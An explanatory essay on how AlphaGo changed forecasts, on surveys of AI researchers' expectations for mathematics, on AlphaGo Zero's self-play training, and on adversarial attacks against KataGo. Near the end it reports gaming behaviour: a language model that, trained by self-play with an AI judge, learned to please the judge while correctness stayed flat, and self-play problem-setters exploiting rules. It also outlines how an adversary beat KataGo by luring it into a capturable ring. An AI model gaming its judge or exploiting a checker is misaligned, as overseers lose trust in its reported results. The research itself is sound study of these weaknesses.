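| Zen at 5 dan on KGS, June 2012 | 4 | 1 | mid-2016 |
| Zen in June 2012, counted as 3 dan | 6 | 1 | mid-2018 |
| Crazy Stone, mid-2014 | 3.5 | 1 | end of 2017 |

The first row uses only what was known at the time. Zen had risen from 1 dan in 2009 to 4 dan in 2011, and American Go E-Journal's *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (2011) reported that it earned the 4 dan rank by winning 60 of 83 games in 24 hours. This row's result is close to Yamashita's four years. The third row allows for the view of European tournament players who thought Zen's server rank overstated its strength, which they put at around 3 dan. The fourth uses handicap play as evidence. By mid-2014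 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a handicap of four stones, which the same conversion treats as worth three and a half.

Bostrom used the same rate of one dan a year but estimated a decade. That implies a gap of about ten ranks, more than twice what the handicap games showed. He may have counted a 6 dan amateur's path through all nine professional ranks as nine or ten full steps, although those ranks span less than three stones. Either way, his published premise supports an earlier date than his conclusion.

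The trend was not very smooth. Computers played humans with 29 handicap stones in 1998, seven in 2009, four in 2012, still four in 2014, and none in 2015. In 2014, an observer could reasonably have thought that the method had reached its limit. The older data are also poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* reports Fotland's warning that early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no proper ratings. The hardware varied enormously, from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to the large cluster that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui.

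Subject to those reservations, AlphaGo beat Lee between two years earlier and one year later than the trend predicted. The win came about eight years earlier than Coulom had forecast and 19 years earlier than Levy had.

### Hardware, data and effort

Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage agreed that it was impressive but argued that a fair comparison with earlier programs had to allow for the resources behind it.

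AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on its hardware. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, it rated about 2,200 Elo points, roughly 270 more than Crazy Stone, or a little over one amateur rank. The largest version tested, with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, rated well over 3,000. Bigger machines therefore added at least 800 points, or about three and a half ranks, to the same software. At one rank a year, earlier programs would have needed three or four years to gain as much. Brundage noted that nobody had run Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster, so the size of AlphaGo's advantage on equal hardware was unknown.

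Brundage made similar allowances for people and data. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, while Zen seems to have been largely the work of one programmer, and Facebook had one or two people on its Go program, darkforest. DeepMind had also gathered a large set of human games, and it was too early to know whether AlphaGo could have managed without them. He thought forecasters should have asked how strong programs would become for a given level of spending, since a company could always decide to spend more.

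Smaller teams' programs were also improving quickly. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, reportedly after its makers added neural networks. The best version of darkforest reached 5 dan, two or three ranks higher than a few months before. Neural networks were therefore already making Go programs stronger, and AlphaGo would have looked like a smaller jump compared with these programs than with the older ones in DeepMind's comparison.

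However, hardware can't explain the whole jump, because the value network added about two amateur ranks on the same machine. Brundage's argument makes the jump look considerably smaller, but a real advance in method remains. He thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the reported trend.

### The argument over sudden progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, drew the opposite lesson. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he pointed out that AlphaGo had gone in five months from beating a European champion to beating one of the best players in the world. He expected more powerful AI to progress the same way, with a promising result followed by a large investment and then a much bigger result before outsiders had adjusted.

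He also saw support for his side of an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to advance through many firms trading specialised components, while Yudkowsky had expected one group with a new insight to leap ahead. DeepMind, he wrote, had overtaken the makers of commercial Go programs without buying anything from them. This is mostly right, but DeepMind did take Monte Carlo tree search from the existing field and learned from games that humans had played on a public server. The rapid gains of Zen and darkforest also suggest that the insight was not DeepMind's alone, though nobody else devoted as many resources to it.

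A third claim was that human ability spans only a narrow part of the possible range, so a program passes through it quickly. While the result of the first game still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky said that a close score, with the winner taking only three games, would surprise him most. The 4–1 result fits the claim of a narrow range, as does Brundage's observation that more hardware alone could carry AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. The claim looks weaker over a longer period. The first Go program appeared in 1968, and programs took decades to climb through the amateur ranks, with quick progress only over the last few stones.

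Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed Yudkowsky's general picture in a 2021 debate, which also led both men to make forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano expects progress to be fairly smooth wherever many well-funded groups compete, because they will already have taken the easy gains. He thinks jumps are more likely in neglected areas such as Go before 2014, when hobbyists and small academic groups wrote most of the programs. People who share his view also point out that extrapolating the trend in Go programs' ranks gives a date within about two years of the match.

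In the same debate, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. He said he had agreed with them at the time and changed his views afterwards. The forecasts on the two public sites were much higher, at 65% and 64%. When others pointed this out, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters, not all users. Some individuals gave figures near 20%, but more than 80% of the forecasters on Metaculus gave higher ones.

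The trend makes it hard to describe AlphaGo as a ten-year leap. It does not rule out Yudkowsky's broader worry, because a forecaster in 2014 had no way to know that Google would spend so much on a board game. An outsider following only the published results would have seen two years of little progress and then a four-stone improvement. How much this matters for another field depends on whether it has few people and little money, as computer Go did in 2014, or already has large companies competing in it.

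### What experts said they had got wrong

Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go*, collected experts' reactions the day after the Fan Hui announcement in early 2016. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that AI researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade. Neither cited an earlier forecast of her own, so these are recollections of what the field had expected.

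Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, revised his expectations more cautiously. He noted that the best players were considerably stronger than Fan, but because Fan had not won a single formal game, Russell could no longer confidently predict that humans would stay ahead for long. Bart Selman, another senior AI researcher, thought superhuman play was now quite likely within reach. He considered AlphaGo a bigger advance in AI than Deep Blue because it combined deep learning with search. Rossi expected the same techniques to work outside games, though she did not say where. None of the four mentioned mathematics.

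Levy was the most direct, writing "I was wrong". He attributed his mistake to not foreseeing that Hassabis would take up Go, and added that at least he had not bet on his prediction this time.

Yudkowsky revised his views twice within a week. In his commentary after the second game, he suspected that AlphaGo was far beyond Lee and that moves professionals saw as mistakes were really too good for them to understand. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game through a real mistake, he added a note saying that the loss had surprised him and that programs stronger than humans might keep flaws humans can exploit for longer than he had thought.

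## What AI researchers expected of mathematics after the match

The experts who reacted to AlphaGo in early 2016 talked about Go and about AI in general. The first systematic record of what AI researchers expected of mathematics comes from a survey that ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, starting seven weeks after the last game in Seoul. Later surveys repeated its questions, so the answers can be tracked over seven years, but it is much harder to tell whether the match affected them.

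### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in machine learning. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to answer.

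The survey listed 32 milestones and gave each respondent four at random. Two of the 32 were mathematical. One was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for the leading mathematics journals of the time, and coming up with the theorems was part of the task. The other was to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition". Another milestone concerned Go. AlphaGo had already beaten one of the best players, so the survey asked when a program would do so while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". According to a note, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life.

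Respondents had to say when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but people answered them differently. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a longer report by the group that ran the survey, gives the raw answers to both.

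| Milestone | Respondents | Averaged forecast: years until a 50% chance | Middle answer of those who gave years | Middle answers of those who gave chances (within 10, 20 and 50 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 31 | 43.4 | 50 | 5%, 20%, 40% |
| Putnam | 45 | 33.8 | 35 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| Go with a human amount of practice | 42 | 17.6 | 8.5 | 10%, 25%, 60% |

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the chance of success rose over time. They then averaged the curves and reported the point where the average reached 50%. The paper calls this averaged forecast a median, though it is not the middle answer in the group. Counting from mid-2016, the forecast is about 2060 for theorems, 2050 for the Putnam and 2034 for Go.

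Forecasts for the Go milestone depended heavily on how the question was asked. The typical respondent asked for years put a 90% chance on reaching it within 19.5 years, while the typical respondent asked for probabilities gave only a 25% chance within 20 years. These average to a little under 60%, which is consistent with the averaged forecast reaching 50% slightly earlier, at 17.6 years. That date combines the views of two groups that disagreed sharply, and it may not match anyone's actual opinion. The gaps were smaller for the two mathematical milestones, where respondents asked for probabilities were again more pessimistic.

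Under either version, mathematics looked very distant. Of all 32 milestones, publishable theorems had the latest averaged date and the Putnam had the second latest, slightly later than the 33 years for a best-selling novel. The respondents also forecast when machines would do every task, including proving theorems, better and more cheaply than human workers, and their averaged answer was 45 years.

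The respondents might have given even later dates for replacing mathematicians. When the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the averaged date for automating all occupations was 122 years away. AI Impacts warns that asking about "math researcher" as a job would probably produce a later date than asking about theorems.

### The missing baseline

No earlier survey used the same questions as the 2016 survey, so its results can't show how the match changed researchers' expectations. Grace wrote that, as far as she knew, most of the milestones had never been forecast before.

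The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison concerns AI in general. According to AI Impacts, median dates for something like human-level AI were between 2035 and 2050 in earlier surveys, and the median answer to the most similar question in 2016 was 2057. The later date doesn't show that researchers lost confidence after AlphaGo won, because the 2016 definition was stricter and should produce later dates. It required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, while an earlier survey's definition required them to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The comparison gives no sign of a surge in confidence either.

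The 2016 survey, taken seven weeks after the match, suggests that the match did not convince AI researchers that machines would soon do research mathematics. The typical respondent who gave probabilities put a 5% chance on AI proving publishable theorems by 2026. The match could still have brought the expected date forward, say from 2080 to 2060, but few people would describe even that large a change as the moment when the field began to expect AI mathematicians.

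### Forecasts about mathematics from before 2016

Individual predictions give only a rough idea of earlier opinion, because they vary widely and the people who published them had thought about the subject far more than most.

The best-known early forecast was much too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. They made a similar prediction about the world chess championship, which took almost 40 years to come true.

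Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, took up the question 16 years before the match in his essay *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000). He imagined that computers would first be partners, suggesting ideas and checking examples in conversation with a mathematician. He thought they would later become better than people at finding proofs, which could well happen by the end of the 21st century and would leave very little of the mathematician's present job. The 2016 survey's date of about 2060 falls within his limit, so it is hard to say which forecast was more optimistic.

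Josef Urban, who builds programs that prove theorems automatically, made more precise forecasts in 2014 and offered to bet on them. Automatic provers could then prove about 40% of the main theorems in Mizar and Flyspeck, two large collections of formal mathematics. Urban expected them to prove 60% within ten years and 80% within 20, using the same hardware. He also expected that within 25 years computers would correctly translate half of the statements in master's-level textbooks into formal mathematics.

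His targets were easier than the survey's milestone, because the theorems in both collections already had proofs. But he was extrapolating from the recent progress of theorem provers, without reference to Go, so a specialist could have good reasons to expect rapid progress in mathematics two years before AlphaGo played Lee. The typical machine learning researcher in the 2016 survey probably knew little about this work, which may partly explain why the survey's dates were so late.

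### The same questions in 2019, 2022 and 2023

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the exercise in autumn 2019 with authors from the 2018 conferences. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 296 gave usable forecasts. The survey included 18 of the original milestones, among them both mathematical ones but not Go. It asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. This should take longer, since a laboratory has to decide to attempt it.

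The forecast dates for mathematics still became much earlier. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method, which took the median across respondents of the numbers describing their curves instead of averaging the curves. By this measure, the date for publishable theorems was 11.9 years earlier than in 2016, and the date for the Putnam was 29.3 years earlier.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two later, larger surveys. The first had 738 respondents in summer 2022 (a 17% response rate), and the second had 2,778 in October 2023 (15%). Both surveys returned to the original wording and asked when the milestones would be feasible.

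The writer Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. For the 2016 survey, he took the median answers of the people who gave years, 50 for theorems and 35 for the Putnam, and added them to 2016 to get 2066 and 2051. The 2017 paper's dates are 2060 and 2050 because they come from averaged forecasts. Alexander's 2022 dates appear to be medians too. Zhang and colleagues also published medians for 2019, so medians are available for three of the four surveys.

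| Survey | Publishable theorems | Putnam | Go with a human amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 50 years (2066) | 35 years (2051) | 8.5 years (2024–25) |
| September–October 2019 | 20 years (2039) | 12.5 years (2031–32) | not asked |
| June–August 2022 | 15 years (2037) | 5 years (2027) | 10 years (2032) |
| October 2023 | no significant change from 2022 | no significant change from 2022 | no significant change from 2022 |

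Between 2016 and 2022, researchers became far more optimistic about AI in mathematics and less optimistic about most other milestones. Their expected date for theorems moved 29 years earlier and their date for the Putnam moved 24 years earlier, the two largest shifts among the 32 milestones. The next largest was 14 years, for the best-selling novel. Only two other dates moved earlier, by four years and one year, and the remaining 27 moved later. One of those 27 was the date for learning Go in a more human way, which slipped by seven and a half years.

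The 2023 survey had about 250 estimates per milestone, many times more than in 2016. Among respondents who gave years, the typical estimate of the time until AI proves publishable theorems differed from the 2022 figure by about a month, with a margin of error of seven years either way. The estimates were about three years shorter for the Putnam and a year and a half shorter for Go, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

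The 2023 survey also added a harder question about when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one without further human input. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions announced in 2000, each with a $1 million reward. Respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem or prove publishable theorems. So even after a big shift towards optimism, they still considered research mathematics unusually difficult for machines.

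### Possible reasons for the shift

Progress in language models, which learn to produce text by predicting it, almost certainly influenced the 2022 answers. By then such models could write computer code and had solved some competition problems in mathematics. But most of the fall in the forecasts came before GPT-3, the 2020 model that made the wider field pay attention to language models. By the autumn 2019 survey, the median forecasts in the table had already fallen by 27 of the eventual 29 years for theorems and almost 20 of the eventual 24 years for the Putnam.

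There had been some progress with language before then. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, may explain the earlier date for the novel, but they don't offer a similar explanation for the mathematical milestones. Language models alone also don't easily explain the 2023 answers. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date for machines doing every task better than humans moved 13 years earlier between those surveys, from 2060 to 2047, but the date for publishable theorems stayed about the same.

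Small samples could account for some of the change in the median, which fell from 50 years to 20. Only 16 people gave estimates for theorems in 2016, and 20 did in 2019. The mean barely changed, from 41.9 years to 39.9, and because the surveys were three years apart, the mean date moved a year later. In both surveys at least a quarter of respondents said 50 years or more. In 2016 a quarter had also said 20 years or fewer, so a few more such answers would have lowered the median a lot.

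In 2016, the Putnam answers were even more scattered, ranging from five to 1,000 years. Zhang and colleagues ran two statistical tests on each milestone. The change for the Putnam was significant on only one of them, and the change for theorems on neither.

The two surveys also had mostly different respondents. Researchers who had studied in Asia tended to give earlier dates for advanced AI, and their share of respondents with known backgrounds rose from about 33% in 2016 to 39% in 2019. That change is too small to explain a shift of decades, though it could have contributed.

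Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 2016 respondents and could match 49 of them with their earlier answers. As a group, those who gave years put the milestones slightly further away than before, perhaps because the question now required a public achievement. Only one of them had given years for the Putnam. That person put an even chance 200 years away in 2016 and five years away in 2019.

Sampling error is a less plausible explanation for the shift over the whole period to 2023. The last two surveys were much larger than the first and agreed with each other. The 45 people's answers to the Putnam question in 2016 were also consistent across its two versions, and the 27 who gave probabilities put only a 5% chance on AI reaching the milestone within ten years. The size of the shift is uncertain, and for theorems it could be 12 or 27 years by 2019, depending on the statistic. The direction is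 fairly certain for the Putnam and likely for theorems.

The 2016 survey asked for the chance that a milestone would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years, while the 2019 survey asked about one, five and ten years. The typical chance given for reaching the Putnam milestone within ten years rose from 5% to 50%. Some of that increase may come from the change of dates, because ten years went from the shortest period offered to the longest, and people tend to give higher numbers at the far end of a scale. The change can't explain all of the increase, since respondents who gave years instead of chances were asked the same question in both surveys and also became more optimistic.

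Alexander explains the surveys' odd results by suggesting that people name a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. He calls this Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not impossible might say "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022, so the predicted date moves back six years without any change of opinion. Across all the milestones, the typical slip was three years, halfway between the zero expected if people kept to a fixed date and the six expected if they always named the same number of years.

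This habit explains why most dates became later, but not what happened to mathematics. It would have kept proving theorems 50 years away and the Putnam 35 years away, so the dates in the 2022 survey would have been 2072 and 2057. Respondents instead gave 2037 and 2027, so they must have stopped thinking of these as the hardest kind of task.

The newer forecasts may not have been careful estimates either. In Alexander's list for 2022, 16 of the 32 milestones have the date 2027, exactly five years ahead. They include the Putnam, folding laundry, assembling Lego sets and winning the World Series of Poker. A program had already beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, and Alexander's judges counted that milestone as achieved. "Five years" seems to have been the standard answer for anything expected fairly soon, which by then included the Putnam.

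*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the respondents' typical predictions for narrow tasks a Brier score of 0.21 and considers this fairly good. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so 0.21 is only modestly better than that. Neither mathematical milestone had been reached when the forecasts were scored, so the score is weak evidence of how well the respondents understood mathematics.

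### What the surveys imply about 2016

Researchers surveyed in May and June 2016 already knew that AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1, and they still put research mathematics last on a list of 32 milestones. The large change in expectations came at some point in the next three years, among a new group of respondents, so news of the victory alone can't explain it.

The match may still have affected researchers' expectations indirectly. It may have drawn people and money into AI, and DeepMind followed it in 2017 with programs that learned Go without any human games. Either could have led researchers to reconsider mathematics by 2019. They gave dates and probabilities for the milestones but weren't asked for their reasons, so this influence can't be separated from that of language models, better theorem provers or general enthusiasm for the field.

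The respondents were also machine learning researchers, and few of them would have known what a top mathematics journal requires or how strong automatic provers had become. The surveys did not include mathematicians, so they are not evidence that the match changed mathematicians' expectations.

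## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning without human games

Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, DeepMind removed human games from AlphaGo's training and produced a much stronger program. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, started with the rules of Go and learned the rest by playing against itself. AlphaZero, a more general version announced two months later, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both programs prompted new predictions about what machines might do in science, including some about mathematics.

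### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network where AlphaGo had two. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each move, written p, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It started with random weights, so its first outputs were worthless. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it by repeating four steps:

1. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. The search uses p to decide which moves to examine and v to judge the positions it reaches.
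2. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of the game the program picks its move at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then plays the next games.

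The adjustment in the last step makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second is the negative sum of π times log p over all moves, which is smallest when p equals π. The third is a small penalty on large weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

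Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search spends 400 simulations on A, 1,120 on B and 80 on C, so π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The second term is

−(0.25 × ln 0.6 + 0.70 × ln 0.3 + 0.05 × ln 0.1) = 1.09

and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term adds 0.8² = 0.64. Training therefore makes B more likely in similar positions and raises the estimate of the player's chances.

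DeepMind added two safeguards. It mixed random noise into the move probabilities p at the start of each search, so that any move might be tried. It also tested each new version of the network over 400 games against the best one so far, and used the new version for self-play only if it won more than 55% of them.

### Why search provides the lesson

The loop works because a network with search usually chooses better moves than the same network without it. The network evaluates a position without looking ahead, while the search follows the likely moves forward and finds that some of them fail. In the example, the network rated A higher, but the search found better positions after B. After training, the network rates B higher from the start, so the next search can use its 1,600 simulations to look further ahead. Even in the finished program, search raised the network's rating from 3,055 to 5,185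 Elo.

Although the search relies on the network's own estimates, the results of the games keep the training from becoming circular. Near the end of a game, the rules determine who has won, however poor the network's judgement is. The network can therefore learn to judge late positions first, and later searches can use those judgements to improve play earlier in the game.

AlphaGo's self-play training in 2016 rewarded every move of a won game, including blunders. In AlphaGo Zero, the search's move probabilities, π, gave the network a separate target for each position, regardless of who won. The network trained by self-play in 2016 also guided the search less well than the one trained on human games, perhaps because it concentrated on single moves. AlphaGo Zero's search always tried some alternatives, and π kept some probability on them. AlphaGo Zero also did without playouts and hand-designed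 inputs, and its network received as input only the stones in the current position and a few earlier ones.

### Three days and forty days

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, at roughly 0.4 seconds a move. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, DeepMind matched it against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same time limits as in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It used four TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. AlphaGo Zero learned in days, but it needed about a hundred times as many games as Lee may have played in his life.

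A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. DeepMind then rated its programs at five seconds a move:

| Program | Human games in training | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

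AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. Master used the same training method but started from human games. It also kept the playouts and hand-designed inputs, so it is unclear from the score whether the human games themselves held Master back.

For a more direct test, DeepMind trained an identical network to imitate the moves in human games from the KGS server. It predicted 60.4% of the moves correctly, a record at the time. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one beat it within 24 hours, despite being worse at predicting human moves. Self-play was clearly better than pure imitation, though the test did not cover starting with imitation and continuing with self-play.

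The network's design also contributed a lot to the 100–0 score. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Using a residual network, a design from image recognition that makes very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo points over AlphaGo Lee's design. Combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together, these gains make up most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero, so the gap is a poor measure of how much human knowledge had held AlphaGo Lee back.

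The program did rediscover much of that knowledge. After three hours of training it chased captures like a beginner, and after 19 it had grasped the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations they had not known. But it was late to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn early.

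### Chess and shogi

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which dropped the features of AlphaGo Zero that suited only Go. A Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training positions from every one it played. Chess lacks this symmetry, and AlphaZero did not use it. Because chess games are often drawn, AlphaZero's network predicted the expected result rather than the probability of winning. DeepMind also dropped the 400-game test and let the latest network generate all the games.

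AlphaZero trained for nine hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. These times are short because 5,000 TPUs generated the games. A single TPU would have needed about five years to generate the chess games. In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. In shogi, it won 91.2% against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

The chess result was the most disputed. In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero scored 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, lists the complaints that Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, little memory for storing positions, and none of its usual tables of openings and endings. In DeepMind's 2018 match, Stockfish had three hours a game, with 15 extra seconds for each move, and 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess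 championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. It also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book.

The fairer conditions narrowed the lead. A score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and the later score of 57% to about 50. But AlphaZero examined only 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when it had a tenth of the thinking time. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, treats AlphaZero's generality as the main surprise, because specialised programs already played chess and shogi very well.

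### Predictions for science and mathematics

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They hoped similar techniques would work on other structured problems and named protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials, but not mathematics.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, was more interested in how fast the program had improved. He took the result as further support for his side of an argument with Robin Hanson, who had thought that accumulated knowledge mattered more than a program's design. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Yudkowsky added that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because reality was more extreme than his own position.

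He conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and this limits the argument considerably. A program can work out good play from the rules of Go alone, but it can't work out from a set of rules how a new drug will affect a patient. Mathematics is closer to Go in this respect, because the rules of proof are exact.

*Truth From Zero?* connected AlphaZero to mathematical proof within two weeks of the program's announcement. It treated the statement "White can win in 15 moves" as a theorem and asked whether AlphaZero's search or a traditional chess search was the better way to prove it. It also suggested turning hard computational problems into games by adding an adversary. A proof that White wins must cover every possible reply, but AlphaZero's search concentrates on the likely ones, so it can find the winning move without proving that the move wins.

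The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz (2018), in the New York Times essay *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine*, imagined a descendant of AlphaZero called AlphaInfinity, a general problem solver that could produce "beautiful proofs" explaining why theorems are true. He contrasted these with the 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. That proof depended on computer calculations that no human could check in full, and it annoyed mathematicians because it did not explain why the theorem was true. Strogatz thought a machine like AlphaInfinity might be "not too distant", but that people would eventually be unable to keep up with it and would have to treat it as an oracle.

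The essay is good evidence that a prominent mathematician had linked self-play with proof before the 2019 survey. But it gives no date or probability, and its argument is an analogy with the elegance of AlphaZero's chess. Strogatz also noted that AlphaZero could not explain the principles it seemed to have discovered.

### What the programmers supplied

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as "tabula rasa", or a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) pointed out that the programmers had built in the tree search, the rules, the shape of the board and a network design that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board. In AlphaGo Zero they had also built in the board's symmetries. He concluded that the methods might be enough for two-player games with no chance or hidden information, in which one side's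 gain is the other's loss, but not necessarily for anything else.

The two sides mostly agreed on the facts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had listed the rules, the scoring system, the grid and the symmetries as knowledge the program used. They had shown that a program could learn without human games, which is a narrower claim than saying it could learn from nothing. Marcus also complained that DeepMind had not tried the method on Atari video games. DeepMind did so in 2020 with MuZero, which searched using a learned model of each game instead of the game's rules.

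Self-play also needs a clear result. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes self-play on school-level mathematics word problems in which a language model without access to the answers judged the solutions. The program learned to satisfy the judge, and the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In Go the rules decide the winner, so this kind of training cannot reward anything other than winning.

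In Go, both sides have the same task, and each improvement makes the opponent harder to beat. Mathematics has no opponent, so an obvious substitute is for one program to set problems that another solves. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), which concerns training programs to write software, warns that a problem-setter with enough freedom has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the solver does. More self-play can then lead the problem-setter to exploit the rules more instead of setting better problems.

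### Beating superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, self-play left serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which also learned through self-play. They trained an adversary program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. The adversary could also query KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies.

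The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The adversary was a poor player and lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

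More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when running ten million simulations a move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo program on the KGS server, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones.

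KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training restored much of its success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. The table gives the best-known results, with one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The first two rows share an adversary, as do the two for December 2023. Every other row has a different one.

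| Program attacked | Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More such training | 65,536 | 56% |
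| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But learning to resist one ring did not help KataGo against others, even when the differences were trivial to a human player. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

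The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that a different opponent would create. They could not rule out a general weakness in neural networks.

### Strong play and perfect play

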